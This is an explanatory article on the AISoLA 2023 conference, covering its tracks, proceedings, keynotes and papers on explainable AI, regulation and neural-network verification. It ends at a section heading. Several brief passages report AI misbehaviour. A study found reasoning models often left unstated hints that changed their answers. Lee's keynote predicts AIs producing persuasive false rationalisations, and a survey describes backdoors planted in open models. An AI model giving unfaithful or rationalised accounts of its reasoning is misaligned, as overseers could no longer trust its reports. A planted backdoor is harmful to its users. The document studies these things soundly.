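# AISoLA 2023: the first conference on "Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality"

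## How the conference was organised and what it published

AISoLA 2023 was an academic conference about how to use artificial intelligence (AI) safely and responsibly. It met on Crete from 23 to 28 October 2023 under the title "Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality" and was the first in what has become an annual series. Bernhard Steffen, a computer scientist at TU Dortmund in Germany, was symposium chair and programme chair. He specialises in the mathematical checking of software, but the conference also invited philosophers, psychologists, lawyers, economists and social scientists.

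AISoLA grew out of ISoLA, the International Symposium on Leveraging Applications of Formal Methods, Verification and Validation, and added an A to the front of its name. ISoLA dates from 2004, according to the *Preface* to a volume of doctoral papers (Jörges, Saay and Smyth, 2025). Steffen leads it with Tiziana Margaria of the University of Limerick. ISoLA aims to bring people who build rigorous software tools together with the engineers who might use them. Its sessions consist of several 20-minute talks followed by a half-hour panel.

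Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted the new conference. Bernhard Steffen explains how in *Let's Talk AI with Bernhard Steffen* (Steffen and Steffen, 2025), an interview Barbara Steffen held with him on Crete. He had watched many waves of AI hype and came to neural networks late. His group had earlier found a way to explain random forests, an older method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, by turning the forest into a single tree. The same approach worked for neural networks in principle, but only for small ones. The power of the language models that followed was "like a shock" to him, and his conviction that they would affect everybody's life became the driving force behind AISoLA.

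### Proofs and statistics

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts those numbers so that its outputs are correct more often. A deep neural network (DNN) has many layers, each working on the output of the one before. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text to generate text or code. Programmers don't write the rules that a neural network follows, which is awkward for a research community whose tools were developed for hand-written programs.

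That community works with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does it. A specification is a precise statement of required or forbidden behaviour, such as that a train's doors never open while it is moving. Formal verification proves that the system meets its specification for every input or behaviour the specification covers, including those no tester would think to try. Steffen describes two main ways to get such a proof for a program. In theorem proving, an expert guides software through the proof, which is laborious even for small applications. Model checking runs automatically and can handle larger systems, but someone must first find a suitably simplified description of the system.

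The first difficulty with neural networks is specifying what they should do. Nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian looks like. Falk Howar and Hardi Hungar, who organised the conference's track on driving, made a similar point in their announcement on AISoLA's *Tracks* page. They wrote that traffic is too varied, and sensor readings too complex, for anyone to specify perception by hand. They added that deep learning does the job well, but that validating the result remained an open problem.

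A statistical guarantee is less demanding. It limits how often a system fails, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions about its inputs. Suppose a network passes 3,000 independent tests without an error, on inputs drawn at random from the conditions it will meet in use. If it failed once in a thousand times, the chance of passing every test would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Its operators can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand times. They still do not know which inputs make it fail, and the bound no longer holds if conditions in use differ from those in the tests.

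AISoLA's *Call for Papers* based one of the conference's main themes on this difference. The organisers wrote that statistical guarantees ensure "that failures are rare", while verification "excludes errors". They wanted to know how far either could go, and whether, for instance, driving systems based on deep learning could become reliable enough for responsible use. Steffen is fairly relaxed about the weaker kind. He says in the interview that a probabilistic answer may disappoint someone checking a traditional program, but it seems natural for something that learned by statistical methods, and that statistical techniques still work on larger networks, where all the others fail. The organisers' contrast slightly overstates what verification does, since a proof excludes only the errors that the specification describes.

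### Five concerns and eleven tracks

The organisers wrote on AISoLA's home page that "AI is not quite ready for practice" and that practice was not quite ready for AI. Systems that had learned from samples could beat top human players at Go, yet they also made what the organisers called "idiotic mistakes", some of them potentially fatal. The organisers therefore limited responsible use to low-risk work, such as drawing pictures, drafting articles, or writing small pieces of code that a person reviews before deployment. In support they cited lawsuits over GitHub Copilot, a code-writing assistant, and over Tesla's automated driving mode, along with continuing worries about fairness. The lawsuits are better evidence that nobody had settled who is responsible when a system fails than of how often systems fail, which explains why a conference with its roots in verification wanted lawyers to take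 part.

The call set out five concerns, A to E, and the organisers announced eleven tracks under them. Concern A, the nature of AI-based systems, covered their particular strengths and weaknesses and how to deal with systems that the organisers believed nobody would ever fully understand. The organisers gave no details of Concern A's only track, A1, beyond "TBA".

Concern B covered ethical, economic and legal implications, including whether to blame the system or its user for an error and who owns a text that ChatGPT generated. Another question was what happens to a programmer who unknowingly uses generated code containing open-source material under a "copyleft" licence, which obliges anyone who passes the code on to share it under the same terms. Track B1, on responsible and trustworthy AI, addressed most of these issues, and its six organisers also asked how much testing and explanation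 each field of use should require at a minimum. George Metakides organised B2, a Monday afternoon session on democracy and the power of a few very large technology companies, with a keynote by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. In B3, Margaria and Ciara Breathnach, also of Limerick, dealt with the digital humanities, chiefly what computing can do for historical documents.

Concern C covered the ISoLA community's own specialty, using formal methods to keep AI under control. Daniel Neider of TU Dortmund and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University ran C1, on the safety verification of DNNs, and used it to collect benchmarks, each made up of a network and a specification on which researchers can try out their verification tools. Neider and Johnson observed that most existing benchmarks tested whether small changes to an image alter a classifier's answer. They wanted examples from other areas,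 such as malware detection and the control of autonomous systems. They offered prizes for the best and planned to pass the benchmarks on to VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural-network verifiers. C2, "Verification meets Learning and Statistics", covered systems that traditional methods can't handle because the systems are enormous, their makers know them only in part, or they run on uncertain real-world data.

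Concern D covered applications. The description of the health care track, D1, ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated most of it. Wolfgang Ahrendt of Chalmers University of Technology and Klaus Havelund of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory organised D2, on AI-assisted programming. They warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions, which they said affects even alert users. D3, "Publishing", has only a title, with no description or organiser. D4 covered driving.

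Concern E was education. Schools and universities could try to ban tools like ChatGPT or rebuild their teaching around them, and the organisers said they favoured rebuilding. The announcement for its only track, E1, repeats the wording of the call and lists nobody to run the track.

Margaria's main impression of the week was that the disciplines used the same words for different things (Margaria and Steffen, 2025, *Let's Talk AI with Tiziana Margaria*). To computer scientists, "governance" means a hierarchy of rules that a technical system enforces case by case, while other participants took it to include surveying the population about its preferences. She thought the groups needed to do fundamental work on a common vocabulary before they could cooperate with less frustration. She was happier with the tracks on medicine and the humanities, where computer scientists and specialists had found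 common ground. She co-organised one of those two tracks and may be biased, but the publications support her view.

### Two volumes and a book of interviews

Authors could publish in two main places, both in Springer's series Lecture Notes in Computer Science (LNCS). The organisers reserved the on-site proceedings for "mature" contributions, according to AISoLA's *Contribute* page, and asked for a first version before the conference. The post-proceedings, on which work began in November, were for papers that could include preliminary results and draw on the discussions on Crete. The table shows where each track's papers were published, counting introductions by the organisers as papers.

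| Track | Organisers | On-site (LNCS 14380) | Post-proceedings (LNCS 14129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 The Nature of AI-based Systems | none named | 0 | 0 |
| B1 Responsible and Trustworthy AI | Baum, Helfer, Langer, Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil, Speith | 0 | 6 |
| B2 Democracy in the Digital Era | Metakides | 0 | 0 |
| B3 Digital Humanities and Cultural Heritage | Breathnach, Margaria | 0 | 10 |
| C1 Safety Verification of DNNs | Neider, Johnson | 10 | 1 |
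| C2 Verification meets Learning and Statistics | Křetínský, Larsen, Jansen, Könighofer | 10 | 0 |
| D1 Health Care | Leucker | 0 | 5 |
| D2 AI Assisted Programming | Ahrendt, Havelund | 5 | 3 |
| D3 Publishing | none named | 0 | 0 |
| D4 Automotive Driving | Howar, Hungar | 1 | 2 |
| E1 Education in Times of Deep Learning | none named | 0 | 0 |
| Keynote paper | | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 27 | 27 |

Although it is called the on-site volume, Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2023) appeared in mid-December 2023, about seven weeks after the conference. It has 456 pages. The 27 papers in its listing on dblp, a computer science bibliography (*1st AISoLA 2023*), are overwhelmingly about verification, and 20 of them come from the two C tracks. Four of the 27 are short introductions by track organisers, and one is a keynote paper by Edward Lee of UC Berkeley. Neider and Johnson's appeal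 for benchmarks evidently worked, since five of the ten papers in their section have the word at the start of their titles.

The second volume, Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2025), has a very different focus from the first. In dblp's listing, 21 of its 27 papers belong to the digital humanities, health care and responsible AI, on subjects from historical causes of death to the approval of medical devices. The volume is open access and dated 2025, but it was available in the OAPEN library by 13 November 2024.

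Much of the split probably comes from deadlines. The organisers of B1 asked only for an abstract of up to 500 words by the end of July 2023 and promised a chance to submit reviewed articles after the conference, so nobody in that track needed a finished paper by the summer. Howar and Hungar announced the driving track late and extended its deadline to 21 July, but their introduction is still the track's only entry in the on-site volume. That volume alone makes AISoLA 2023 look like a verification workshop.

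The announced tracks A1, B2, D3 and E1 have no section in either volume. The abstract for the post-proceedings still lists the nature of AI-based systems and education among the topics, apparently because it repeats the five concerns of the call. Some of the four tracks' subject matter was published under other headings. For example, Ashton Black's paper on computational propaganda and democracy is in the section on responsible AI.

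A third book, *Let's Talk AI*, came out of the same week. According to its *Preface* (Steffen, Lee and Steffen, 2025), Barbara Steffen arranged 23 filmed interviews over five days at the conference, each 15 to 50 minutes long. She later added five online and one each with the chatbots Pi and ChatGPT, for a total of 30. *Let's Talk AI with Computer Science Expert Wolfgang Ahrendt* (Ahrendt and Steffen, 2026) is one of the chapters. Interviewees could choose between a raw transcript and one polished by an AI, and could then edit it. Margaria's chapter mentions a talk from 2024. The published interviews are therefore carefully considered statements by the participants, and only a rough guide to what anyone said on Crete in October 2023.

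### Later editions

AISoLA returned to the same Cretan resort a year later, from 30 October to 3 November 2024, this time overlapping with its parent conference, ISoLA. The organisers now assigned technical work on rigorous tools to ISoLA, and discussion across disciplines about what AI is, how to contain it and how it affects society to AISoLA. The AISoLA tracks on programming, digital humanities, health care, responsible AI and autonomous vehicles continued. Neider and Johnson widened their track to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. Two of the C2 organisers, Kim Larsen and Jan Křetínský, ran a track on statistical model checking, a method that simulates a system many times and uses the results to estimate how likely a property is to hold. ISoLA had already held three sessions on that subject. New tracks dealt with assured autonomy and with models for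 trustworthy autonomous systems. The tracks on democracy, education and publishing did not return.

The 2025 edition met on Rhodes without ISoLA. Cyprus Conferences' *AISoLA 2025* (2025), a report from the organising side, puts attendance at more than 120 people from 15 countries. ISoLA had drawn over 300 from 31 countries the year before, according to Cyprus Conferences' *iSoLA/ AiSoLA 2024* (2024). AISoLA's *Tracks* page for 2025 still listed four of the original subjects: responsible AI, programming, health care and the digital humanities. It also listed materials science, low-code software development and formal methods for "intersymbolic" AI, which combines rule-based and data-driven systems. Neural-network verification, the subject of much of the first volume, no longer had its own track.

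For 2026 the organisers scheduled both conferences on Kos with two days of overlap, ISoLA from 24 to 28 October and AISoLA from 27 to 31 October. The programme on AISoLA's page drops health care and the digital humanities. It adds fault diagnosis, robust generative AI in settings such as robotics and cars, and the use of AI agents in companies, including how much autonomy an agent should have. Of the eleven tracks from 2023, only responsible AI and AI-assisted programming appear in all four programmes. Ahrendt and Havelund, joined by Bernhard Aichernig as a third organiser in 2024, have barely changed their description of the programming track. For 2026 they added coding agents and acknowledged that language models have improved considerably, but kept the original warning that such systems come with no guarantee of correct, safe or secure code.

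## The keynotes and the papers on responsibility, explanation and society

The organisers of the responsible-AI and health care tracks asked how AI systems could explain their decisions to people. Edward Lee warned in his keynote that demanding such explanations could backfire. He summarised the argument on AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* page and published it as *Deep Neural Networks, Explanations, and Rationality* (2023).

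### Lee's case against demanding explanations

Lee begins by strictly defining a rational decision as one reached by reasoning step by step under systematic rules of logic. An ideal explanation is a record of those steps. People often fall short of this. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that a human brain can handle only so much data and complexity, a limit he called bounded rationality. In complicated cases people therefore combine a little reasoning with a lot of intuition. In the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, they rely more on the fast "System 1" than on the deliberate "System 2".

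Lee's next premise is that a deep neural network also works more like System 1. An engineer can follow all of the network's arithmetic and still learn almost nothing that would count as a reason for the decision. In the abstract for a 2022 version of the talk, Lee called the goal of explainable AI "unachievable in any useful form".

However, people are very good at finding reasons afterwards for decisions they made by intuition. Lee predicts that if society insists on rational explanations, engineers will build AIs with the same skill. These AIs could draw on far more precedents than any person, so they could justify any decision, and their justifications would be very hard to refute. People would end up giving the machines more power than if they had never asked for reasons.

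The prediction depends on how people judge explanations. Developers have the incentive Lee describes if people go by how convincing an explanation sounds, but a persuasive falsehood is much less useful to them if somebody compares it with what the system does. In his slides for a talk of the same title in Vienna a month earlier, Lee noted that explanations are particularly useful when the AI is wrong, and those are the cases in which a good rationalisation does the most damage.

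The premise about networks is somewhat dated, because many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which at least looks like System 2. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the written steps match what drives the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, readers could not have learned from the reasoning why the model chose its answer. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The result supports Lee's claim that stated reasons and real causes can differ, though it doesn't show that a model can produce a convincing argument for any decision.

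### Explanations that someone can check

Maike Schwammberger of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology contributed *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness: Only Provably Correct Explanations Can Save the World* (2024) to the responsible-AI track. The paper distinguishes correct explanations from good ones. An explanation is correct if it follows logically from provably correct models of the system and a description of its surroundings. It is good if it also measurably helps a particular group of people understand what happened, which only studies with users can establish.

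Schwammberger's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wants to know why it skipped a room. A faulty sensor may have left a gap in the robot's map, or the robot may have been unable to get over a cable in the doorway. Software would extract the possible causes of each action from the engineers' design models and arrange them in a tree. One path through the tree might trace an emergency brake to an obstacle in the way and an obscured sensor. The software would then tailor the tree to its audience, since a lawyer and a repair technician need different details, and update it when the robot encounters something new. When the paper appeared, this framework was still a concept that Schwammberger and colleagues had tried on a few examples, including a controller for autonomous driving.

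This would rule out Lee's persuasive falsehoods, but only where correct models exist. The vacuum cleaner also contains a learned component that maps the rooms. Schwammberger labels this component a black box in a diagram and lists explanations for probabilistic AI among the challenges still to overcome. So the proposal works best for the hand-built parts of a system, which Lee wasn't worried about.

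Bjørner, Judson and colleagues, in *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, do address neural networks. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) They compute a small, readable program that imitates a network's decisions, which they call a mimic program. Their method takes two inputs:

- a sample of data points, each with the answer that the network gave
- a grammar, which fixes what kinds of statement the program may contain

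For images, the grammar allows only if-then-else statements that compare the brightness of two pixels. A solver searches for a program that fits. Such solvers typically propose a candidate, check it against the sample and use any mismatch to choose the next one.

The finished program gives the same answer as the network on every point in the sample, but Bjørner and colleagues state that they guarantee nothing about any other point. In their example, a network classified one tiny image as a 7 and two others as a 1. One valid program compares a pixel with two of its neighbours, while another compares two entirely different pixels. Both reproduce the network's answers on all three images, and the method can't determine which of them, if either, resembles what the network does.

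The main experiment used 15,170 handwritten 1s and 7s and a network that classified 99% of its test images correctly. To imitate the network on 100 images, a mimic program needed only 13 of the 784 pixels on average. Ordinary decision trees, which standard software learned from the same images, needed 51. The solver took about 19 seconds for 100 images and slowed down steeply as the sample grew, whereas the decision trees were orders of magnitude faster. Programs built from 40 images agreed with the network on about 90% of images drawn from the whole data set, compared with around 50% for a coin flip. The 90% figure comes from ten runs of ten images each, so it could easily be off by several percentage points.

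A second data set contained eight medical measurements for each of 768 people and whether they had been diagnosed with diabetes. The solver usually needed less than a second on this data. The mimic programs were slightly more accurate than decision trees and about the same size, but had longer chains of nested conditions. Bjørner and colleagues see the most potential in tabular data like this.

A mimic program is a rationalisation in Lee's sense, since the solver builds it afterwards without looking inside the network. It is safer than an eloquent paragraph because anyone can run it on new inputs and count how often it disagrees with the network. Other researchers offer guarantees that extend beyond the sample. Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, combine a similar search with statistics, so that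 with high probability the explanation makes few errors. Another approach finds a minimal set of input features that determine the network's answer, whatever values the other features take. Marques-Silva, in *Trustable Explainable AI*, favours logic-based methods of this sort for high-stakes uses, because many popular alternatives come with no guarantee and can be wrong. For neural networks, though, several such methods rely on the same verification tools as safety proofs, so they are also limited in the size of network they can handle.

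### How people react to an explanation

Lee worries about persuasion, and one experiment from the responsible-AI track measured something close to it. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) asked 138 people to imagine that they had applied for a home loan at five banks and that an AI system at each bank had turned them down. One rejection letter gave no reason. Two named a cause, either an insufficient bank balance or an insufficient income. The last two gave advice on how to improve the chance of approval, either by earning 10% more or by asking for 10% less money.

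Participants rated the fairness of the decision at about 2.1 on a five-point scale without an explanation and 3.1 with any explanation. Advice did better than a bare cause, but the difference was smaller, about 0.3 points for fairness and 0.4 for the attractiveness of the bank. Langer and Valera had expected people to prefer the advice that was easier to follow. Participants did find it easier to ask for a smaller loan than to earn more, yet the letter advising a smaller loan made the bank less attractive by 0.2 points. In hindsight this made sense to the researchers, since people who ask for a certain sum usually need it.

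No real loans were at stake in the study. Advice also gives people more information about how the system works, which may explain its benefit. An error in the materials made the comparison even less clear, because one letter gave the bank balance as the reason for the decision instead of the size of the loan.

It matters more for Lee's argument that the researchers made up the reasons. No AI had assessed anybody, and participants could not check the letters' claims, but adding a single phrase made a rejection seem fairer. A lender's plausible but false explanation would probably have seemed just as fair. Real explanations can also mislead. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues showed in 2025 that a list of the most important features, which many companies provide to comply with consumer protection rules, can point people to features they could change without getting a better result.

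### Humans, machines and democracy

David Harel of the Weizmann Institute of Science devoted his keynote to a question that people may soon ask every day, whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. In 1950 the computer scientist Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether an interrogator could tell it from a human. In *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, Harel and Marron (2023) instead ask why the difference matters to the person in the conversation. They cite research suggesting that people are briefer and less polite with chatbots and more likely to swear at them. It isn't clear whether this is because a machine takes no offence or because rudeness to it has no consequences.

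Harel and Marron also ask when a machine should identify itself, and whether it is ever ethical for it to hide what it is. They suggest that hiding it might be acceptable in some cases, such as training a therapist on simulated patients or performances in which the mystery is part of the show. Intermediate cases are harder, such as a doctor reading out advice that a machine composed. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has since settled the simplest case by requiring providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

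Two other keynotes had less to do with these concerns. Matthias Fey, a founding engineer at Kumo.ai, introduced graph neural networks, which work on data made up of objects and the links between them. The network repeatedly updates its description of each object using information from the object's neighbours. Fey argued that models with such structure built in need less computing power than large language models and are easier to explain. Nele McElvany of TU Dortmund spoke on education, together with Ulrich Ludewig. According to *IFS participation at AISoLA* (IFS, TU Dortmund, 2023), they covered the current problems of schooling, then what AI could contribute to assessment, teaching and support for learners.

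Moshe Vardi of Rice University spoke about political polarisation in the United States. He attributed it to two "tsunamis" of the past 40 years: technology, from the IBM PC of 1981 to the dominance of social media, and neoliberal economic policy. He argued that together they divided Americans both economically and in how they think. The timing fits, but much else changed over the same decades, so we can't tell from timing alone how much of the polarisation technology caused.

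In *AI and Democratic Equality*, Black (2025) describes in more detail how technology might do the harm. Black starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that in a democracy everyone must be equally capable of taking full part in politics. A right to vote is of little use to someone who has no time to vote or can't read the ballot. Black adds that people need a fair share of free time and of what Black calls epistemic resources, the information and know-how to form their own beliefs. Free time includes time free from systematic surveillance, because people who could lose their job over a post will not discuss politics openly.

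In Black's view, large technology companies distribute both unfairly. They watch their users constantly while revealing little about themselves, and they select news by what holds attention. Political bots add to the unfairness by drowning out some views and harassing people who hold others. For Black, the fault lies in letting profit decide what citizens see, whether or not targeted advertising changes election results. Studies that find small effects therefore don't undermine the argument, but readers who care mainly about effects have less reason to accept it.

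Black's remedies include more openness about algorithms, public training in technology and a public say in the design of AI systems. Black also suggests that official authorities might control the flow of information according to what is true. This fits badly with the other remedies and with Black's warning, a few pages earlier, that authoritarian regimes rule by controlling what people can know. Black offers these ideas only as a starting point, and this one would need strong safeguards.

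### Risk and regulation

Regulators have to decide which AI systems are dangerous enough to restrict. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, prefer a scheme from disaster planning that divides risk into three components. In an earthquake, the hazard is the tremor, exposure is the people and buildings in the area, and vulnerability is how easily the tremor would harm them. A system that controls road traffic is risky mainly because of the hazard. Recommendation software on a huge platform is risky because of exposure, even if it does little harm to any one user, and a robot that looks after frail people is risky because of their vulnerability. The scheme is useful because it suggests different remedies, such as reinforcing a city's buildings when the earthquake itself can't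 be prevented.

Zanotti and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI, such as large language models, nobody can put meaningful numbers on these components. People use the models for tasks that the developers never planned. It was easy to foresee that criminals would try to write malware with them, but before release nobody had a sound way to estimate how likely this was. The philosophers call this severe uncertainty. It is also a problem for the statistical guarantees that AISoLA's organisers hoped for, which assume that test inputs resemble those in use. After release, developers can at least count incidents, which should reduce the uncertainty somewhat.

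Dominik Hintersdorf, Lukas Struppek and Kristian Kersting surveyed the security and privacy risks of open-source models, which anyone can download and build into a product. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular pattern appears in the input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include that pattern. Openness lets outsiders inspect a model, but it also lets attackers experiment on their own copy, and they may be able to extract private information about the training data from it.

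When the risks of new systems are unknown, authorities can let companies try them out under supervision. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a product for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authority. The AI Act requires every EU member state to set one up or share one with others. Companies that follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith face no fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any damage to third parties.

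*Thinking Outside the Box?* (Ruschemeier, 2024) supports sandboxes but criticises the Act's version of them. Regulators are supposed to learn from sandboxes too, yet the authority may publish its final report only if the company agrees. Customers could also mistake participation for official approval. Ruschemeier's most serious objection is to a separate provision that lets companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside any sandbox. The law treats such a test as authorised 30 days after the application. Ruschemeier expects that companies will choose this easier route and that the authorities will learn nothing as a result.

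The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the deadline for national sandboxes. The European Commission began consulting on a draft of the common rules in December 2025. It was still working out the details in late May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026) calls on the Commission to clarify how sandboxes relate to real-world testing, a point close to Ruschemeier's complaint.

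Sandboxes under the Act also cover only the period before a product goes on sale, but developers often retrain AI systems afterwards. The health care track dealt with this problem for medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that describes future changes to the device's software, how the manufacturer will test them and their possible effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Ludwig Pechmann and colleagues designed CRISP-PCCP, a development method for machine-learning devices, to support this kind of approval. Such plans suit changes that a manufacturer can predict, but a sandbox is better for discovering unexpected effects.

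### Coding historical causes of death

The digital humanities papers were mostly about making old records usable. Bjørn-Richard Pedersen and colleagues tested whether language models could assign modern medical codes to causes of death in British civil registers. Their data covered 19,361 people who died between 1861 and 1901 in Ipswich, Kilmarnock and on the Isle of Skye. GPT-4 chose the correct code for 83% of causes, GPT-3.5 for 69% and Llama 2 for 40%. Conventional machine learning reached 89%. The language models did worse on archaic terms than on terms doctors still use. All three language models are now several generations old, so we can infer little from their scores about how well current models would code the same registers.

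## Proving or estimating that a neural network is safe

An accuracy score, such as GPT-4's 83% on the death registers, describes performance only on the inputs tested. AISoLA's two verification tracks, C1 and C2, dealt largely with untested inputs, using both proofs and statistics.

### How a proof works

To prove a property of a neural network, a program called a verifier must show that every input in a given set produces an output in a set of allowed outputs. There are usually far too many inputs to try one by one. A single input that produces a forbidden output, called a counterexample, is enough to disprove the property.

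The property that researchers check most often is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the answer. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write it as:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⟹ arg max f(x) = arg max f(c)

Here c is the original input, such as a photograph, and x is any altered version of it. The left-hand side limits the size of the change to ε, often by limiting how much any single pixel may change. The network f gives each possible answer a score, and "arg max" picks the answer with the highest score. The formula doesn't require the answer for c to be right. A network that labels a photograph of a cat as a ship, and still does so after every such change, is robust at that photograph. Robustness at one photograph also doesn't guarantee robustness at any other.

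A tiny network is enough to show why such proofs are hard. It uses ReLU, a very common building block that turns negative numbers into zero, so that ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x).

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quantity 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first term is at most 1. The second term is also at most 1, so y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the property. The property is true, but this calculation allows both terms to equal 1 at once, when the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0.

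Splitting the inputs at x = 0.5 fixes this. When x ≤ 0.5, the first term is zero, so y = 1 − 2x, which is at most 1. When x ≥ 0.5, the second term is zero, so y = 2x − 1, which is also at most 1. Therefore y ≤ 1 everywhere.

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, which gives the verifier two cases to consider, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Researchers often test verifiers on ACAS Xu, a set of small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Each of these networks has 300 neurons, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of those cases never occur, and a good verifier rules out large groups of them at once. But the general problem is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

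Without splits, the bounds get looser with each layer, because each layer starts from the exaggerated ranges of the layer before. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason, but that they work well in practice.

The best tools use bounds that depend on x. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. In the example, this limits the first term to x and the second to 1 − x. These bounds add up to exactly 1, so no splitting is needed. Straight-line bounds are rarely this tight for real networks, so the tools also split, but only where the bounds are too loose.

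Even a finished proof may not apply to the program that runs, because most verifiers treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Manino and colleagues give the example of the function x/(|x| + 1), which should never fall as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. They report that rounding errors in networks are large enough to invalidate many existing proofs. One remedy is to verify the network's code, including its rounding. However, when Manino and colleagues gave eight general software verifiers 912 such tasks, the tools on average gave correct verdicts on 11% of them and wrong verdicts on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

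### Aircraft parts and malware

The C1 track's main product was its collection of benchmarks. The five benchmark papers in the on-site volume cover:

- labelling every pixel of a scene (two papers, one of which also covers object detection for driving)
- spotting objects during search and rescue at sea
- classifying malware
- predicting the wear of aircraft equipment

Simon Lutz and Daniel Neider contributed a paper on detecting anomalies in batch distillation, a chemical process. Across the papers, much of the data still came from cameras, but the tasks went well beyond naming what is in a picture.

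Dmitrii Kirov and colleagues wrote both the aircraft benchmark and a longer paper on verifying the same kind of system. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the benchmark, which comes from the company Collins Aerospace. Its three networks estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last, using sensor readings from several successive moments. Maintenance crews could then replace parts when necessary instead of on a fixed schedule. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

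- **Robustness:** the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- **If-then rules:** whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in a range that engineers expect.

The first two apply only near individual data points, while an if-then rule can cover a larger region. All three are closer to an engineer's requirements than pixel robustness is. For instance, an engineer can say whether signs of damage should raise or lower an estimate of remaining life.

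Collins entered this benchmark in VNN-COMP in 2022, the year before AISoLA. Each problem in the competition has a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 of the aircraft problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Each counterexample gives the engineers a specific input on which the network breaks a rule.

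The 2026 competition also had a benchmark on malware classification. The winning tool solved all 150 problems, but SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 149. Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, points out that a benchmark is of little use for measuring further progress if such a tool can solve almost all of it.

### Networks that control a machine

The proofs so far concern a single pass through a network, but a controller runs repeatedly. It reads the state of a machine, which engineers call the plant, issues a command that changes that state, and then reads the new state. An error too small to matter in one round could build up over thousands.

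Schilling, who co-wrote two of the papers at AISoLA 2023, later studied with Zimmermann what can be proved about such a loop (*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, 2024). The reachability problem is to decide whether the system ever reaches a given set of target states from at least one state in a given starting set. If the target states are crashes, the system is safe when it reaches none of them from any starting state. Linear inequalities describe both sets, and the controller is a ReLU network.

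Schilling and Zimmermann prove that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This holds even if the plant only feeds the network's output back as its next input. A network with six hidden layers, three inputs, three outputs and whole-number weights is enough, with a single starting state. One hidden layer is also enough if the number of inputs and outputs can grow.

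The proof uses a neural network to simulate a two-counter machine, a minimal kind of program that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The program's state consists of three numbers, the current line and the values of the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes these numbers and outputs their values after the next instruction. Running the loop therefore runs the program, and the system reaches its target exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that solved every reachability problem could also tell whether any such program stops, which mathematicians have long known is impossible.

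They also have a more positive result for plants that can be described by automata reading infinite strings of digits, including plants that switch between several linear rules. If automata can describe the starting and target sets too, the problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always finds a path to the target if there is one but may run forever if there isn't. This is less helpful for proving safety, because the procedure will eventually detect any dangerous system but may never confirm that a safe one is safe.

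The theorem rules out a universal verifier for this mathematical model with no limit on running time, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular controller is safe. The construction also needs counters that can grow without limit, which no physical machine has.

In practice, researchers try to prove that a system is safe for a limited period. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a friendly competition with ten such control problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed when the car in front suddenly slows down. The tools have to prove that the car keeps a safe distance, but only for the next five seconds and only from starting speeds that vary by less than 1%.

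### Counting failures instead of excluding them

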